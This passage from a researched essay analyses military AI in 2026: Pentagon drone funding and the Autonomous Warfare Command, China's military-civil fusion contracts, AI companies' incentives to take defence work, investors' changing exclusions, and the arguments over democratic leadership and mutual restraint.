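The first two rows must largely overlap, because the whole request for drones and defences against them was about $75 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the rise for the Autonomous Warfare Group appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence office. With its own data centres, the Pentagon would depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for hosting.

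On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. The Pentagon aims to have it operating by 1 October 2027 and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Despite its name, the command would cover unmanned systems in general, including many that a person steers. It would still give autonomous weapons a large organisation whose officers' promotions depend on them, which they have lacked until now. The services are also creating careers in robotics.

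Most of this money has not arrived. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other party's votes. By late October Republicans were too divided to be sure of passing the reconciliation bill, and defence officials were working on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion, according to *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026). *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) points out that the new command's start-up money depends on the same bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's own bill would give the Autonomous Warfare Group an additional $3 billion, according to the committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*.

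A dispute over budget procedure may therefore hold back more military AI in 2027 than eight years of protest have. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained that the military was too slow to learn from modern battlefields, and they wanted steady yearly funding instead of "one-time infusions of cash". They had no moral objection, and even their $3 billion is 13 times what the group received the year before.

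### What three wars taught the buyers

In Ukraine, buyers learned that autonomy helps against jamming, which often cuts a drone's radio link in the last seconds before impact. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that ordinary attack drones hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time, and that software that steers the final approach raises this to 70 or 80%. On those figures, an army with the software needs far fewer drones to hit each target. A person still picks the target for most of these drones, but an army that has bought the guidance software has less left to build if it wants the drones to pick targets too.

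American officials drew a broader lesson about speed. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters in April that drones now evolve in weeks, while defence production usually takes years. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars" but that a military needs a system built to adapt.

The war in Gaza showed how many targets software can produce and how little people may check them. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds checking each one, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify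 militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Campaigners took the report as a warning, but a buyer who cared mainly about speed could see it as a reason to want such a system.

The Pentagon saw its targeting software work at scale in the 2026 campaign against Iran, but the war also used up money for buying more. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that military commands mostly pay for such software from the same accounts as training and maintenance. The war had cost at least $29 billion by May and drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, with nothing set aside for AI software. Lackey's company sells military planning software and would profit if money were set aside for AI software, but the budget figures are public.

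### China's civilian suppliers

American officials usually name China as the rival that makes military AI urgent. China's government has tried for years to bring civilian companies and universities into military work, a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The best public evidence of the result is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which collects 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024.

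State-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties still took 11 of the top 15 places. But 243 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts. Civilian universities won contracts too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

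These contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that disclosed a value came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The notices leave out classified work, so they don't measure China's total effort, and some companies may have state ties they don't report. They are better evidence that organisations were willing to supply the military. They list 3,789 bidders, so a company that declined on principle would have had many rivals ready to take its place. The military seems to be looking for commercial suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found the military's published requests "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities, probably to attract such suppliers.

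The Chinese military may not need a willing supplier to obtain language models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reported that a US congressional investigation found purchasing notices naming DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and other Chinese open-weight models. In one July notice, the military asked for DeepSeek in a cyber training facility, to support "intelligent attack". In another, it required four families of models to run on a network with no internet connection. The investigators did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek, and the notices show only what the military wanted to buy.

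Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). So building better American models can also help China's military, even if the aim is to stay ahead of China, and whether or not the companies that make them work for the Pentagon.

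### Why a small contract matters to a large company

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were worth up to $200 million each, which was a small part of OpenAI's business. When OpenAI signed, its annualised revenue was a little over $10 billion, so the full $200 million, if paid in a single year, would have been about 2% of it. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune relayed, and the same payment would have been 0.4%.

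Military work matters to companies mainly for reasons other than direct revenue. A boycott that cost OpenAI 0.4% of its sales for a year would have cancelled out the revenue from its contract. If that revenue were all that mattered, a cautious executive might have decided that military work was not worth the trouble.

Defence contractors also buy AI for the ordinary work of their engineers, lawyers and clerks, so a government that tells them to avoid a supplier can take away far more business than its own contract was worth. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue lost 4% of it this way, it would lose $2 billion a year, ten times the full value of a 2025 agreement. Anthropic told a court that it feared losing multiple billions of dollars.

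Government goodwill also affects a company's costs and what it is allowed to do. Federal officials decide which chips and models it may export, whether to bring antitrust cases against it, and how quickly it gets permits for data centres on federal land. They can also support or oppose state laws on AI. None of these decisions is supposed to depend on a Pentagon contract, but an executive who has seen how the government treated Anthropic may worry that some will.

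A first contract can also lead to bigger ones. Before a company can compete for a large programme, it needs security clearances, approved servers and officers who know its product, and it gets these through small contracts. The planned data centres alone would cost almost 150 times as much as one of the 2025 agreements. They may never be funded, but a company that waits until they are will be behind those that started earlier.

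A large AI company could easily do without the Pentagon's money, but it would find it much harder to do without the government's goodwill. The more its other business depends on official decisions, the more it can lose by refusing military work, so the argument that such companies can afford to refuse is weaker than it sounds.

### Companies that chose the work, and investors who came back

Some companies have no civilian reputation to protect from military work. Palantir, founded in 2003 with early money from the CIA's venture fund, earned about 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024. Palmer Luckey and several partners started Anduril in 2017 to build autonomous systems for defence. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, makes military AI and attack drones, some of them for Ukraine. It says it exists to protect democracies.

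People who join these companies know what they will be building, so a colleague's petition against weapons is unlikely to get far. The companies' investors also chose the work. Dissent is still possible, but the thirteen Palantir employees who condemned the company's work for the Trump administration in a May 2025 letter had already left.

Campaigners have found one indirect way to press an investor in military AI, which is through his other business. In June 2025 the investment firm of Daniel Ek, Spotify's co-founder, led a €600 million investment in Helsing, whose board Ek chairs. Several bands, including Deerhoof and Massive Attack, then pulled their music from Spotify or asked their labels to. The protest embarrassed a consumer brand that had nothing to do with weapons, but it achieved none of the five outcomes, and Helsing kept the money.

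Companies founded for defence work also push for more of it. Lackey writes that the newer defence-technology companies still receive less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract money, and that most of them need government contracts to give investors a return. Some have influence over what the Pentagon will want next. Hegseth named Luckey, Elon Musk and the politician Newt Gingrich as co-directors of Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies the military will need in future wars. Luckey and Musk run companies that could sell those technologies.

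Many European investors used to limit their investment in the arms industry but have loosened those limits since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The Swedish bank SEB barred its funds from investing in arms companies in 2021, then allowed six of the funds to do so again from April 2022. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lender, used to support dual-use projects only if most of their expected revenue came from civilian customers. It dropped that rule in 2024 and began to finance some purely military projects in 2025, though not weapons or ammunition. Also in 2025, Allianz Global Investors relaxed its limits on military equipment for some sustainable funds.

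A fund that tracks the world's stock markets can drop Textron with almost no effect on its returns, but dropping the largest technology companies could affect them noticeably. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusion process of the country's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, pending a review of the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent.

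Investors have mostly limited their exclusions to weapons that treaties ban, such as cluster munitions and landmines. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so a fund that uses the law as its standard has no reason to exclude the companies that make them.

### The argument that democracies must lead

When Google dropped its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the new principles by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security, among other aims. They did not mention autonomous weapons. To justify military AI, the argument needs five steps:

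1. States are competing for leadership in AI.
2. Leadership in AI brings military advantage.
3. It is better for democracies to have that advantage than for authoritarian states to have it.
4. Democracies will keep it only if their AI companies work with their armed forces.
5. AI companies should therefore do military work, without ruling out weapons in advance.

The Pentagon's strategy and China's purchases both indicate that the competition is real. The military advantage is also real, but it depends less on having the best model than the word "leadership" suggests. For example, a drone that keeps flying when its radio link fails needs cheap, reliable software. If Hegseth is right about Ukraine, the side that adapts fastest wins, and a lead of a few months in language models does not guarantee faster adaptation.

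Most people in democracies would accept that an elected government should not be weaker than an authoritarian one that threatens it. Ukraine is the clearest case, and anyone who asks its engineers to refuse to work on autonomous drones has to explain how else the country should defend itself. But the reason for preferring elected governments depends on how they use their power, and a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens without proper legal limits weakens that reason. A company can therefore share Google's premise and still refuse surveillance work.

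Democracies need help from their AI industry as a whole, but usually not from any one company, as the replacement of Claude showed.

Even if all of this is true, a company can work with armed forces without accepting every use. Google under its 2018 principles and Anthropic until 2026 sold to the military while excluding some uses. The Pentagon's side replies that a rival would not accept such limits. That may be true, but it has to be shown for each use. Mass surveillance of Americans, for instance, would do little to help the United States fight China.

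Unreliable weapons are also dangerous to the side that has them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which work largely automatically, shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. Commanders have selfish reasons to want testing and human control, and this may be a better argument to put to the Pentagon than an appeal to conscience. Hegseth's answer was that delay is even riskier. That could be right for a country under attack, but the United States is not fighting for its survival and usually has time to test a system for longer.

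### Could restraint be mutual?

The argument from rivalry also assumes that if one side holds back, the other will not. Whether that is true depends on what each state wants most. Suppose both would rather hold back together than race. If each would most like to have the weapon alone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each is tempted to build it whatever the other does. If each would most like joint restraint, they are in an assurance game, and each will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

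Blinding lasers were probably close to an assurance game, because armies had little use for them, but the secret Soviet programme showed that biological weapons were not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement with no provision for inspections, and it too required little sacrifice, because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war.

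Drones that choose their own targets look more like a prisoner's dilemma, because they are useful and cheating on an agreement to limit them would be hard to detect. Mutual restraint therefore seems possible for a few uses that frighten everybody, especially nuclear command, but unlikely for the kind of autonomy that armies value in Ukraine. China's willingness to consider a new protocol on autonomous weapons has not been tested, because Russia and the United States opposed a stronger mandate first.

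### Does pressure fall only on open societies?

Nearly all the successful protests by technology workers took place in democracies, where staff can leak documents, journalists can publish them and a company can refuse its government without its managers going to prison. Critics argue that such protests weaken only the countries that tolerate them.

Dissent in Russia shows how dangerous speaking out can be. In February 2022 thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the invasion of Ukraine. In March a new law threatened up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. Many people then left the country instead. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that December that about 100,000 technology specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad and not returned. Some left for reasons of conscience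 and others to avoid conscription or follow their employers, but nobody knows the proportions. Their departure may have slowed Russian military AI (outcome 3), but it did not stop Russia from building the V2U, a drone that can find its own targets.

Public refusal of military AI work seems to be very rare in China. One exception is the robot maker Unitree, which promised in 2022 not to arm its machines. Chinese technology workers can organise, as they did in 2019 with an online campaign against working from nine to nine, six days a week, but that campaign was about their own hours. Researchers may also quietly avoid military projects, which procurement records would not show. But the number of companies and universities bidding for military contracts suggests that the Chinese military has no shortage of help.

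Pressure can work across borders when researchers want something from abroad. KAIST gave its assurance within days because it valued its foreign partners. Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong have such partners too. After a US congressional report in September 2024 criticised the ties between American universities and China's defence sector, the University of California, Berkeley ended a partnership with Tsinghua and the University of Michigan ended one with Shanghai Jiao Tong, according to McFaul and colleagues. This pressure came more from politicians than from scientists, and they wanted the universities to separate rather than the Chinese partners to promise to stop military work. A university has less reason to make such a promise once it has lost its partner.

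The critics are right that the pressure is uneven, but the harm to democracies has been small so far. Other American companies replaced Google and Anthropic, so China gained an advantage only while the replacements were worse, and there is little sign that they were worse for long. The critics' objection would be serious if every leading American company refused.
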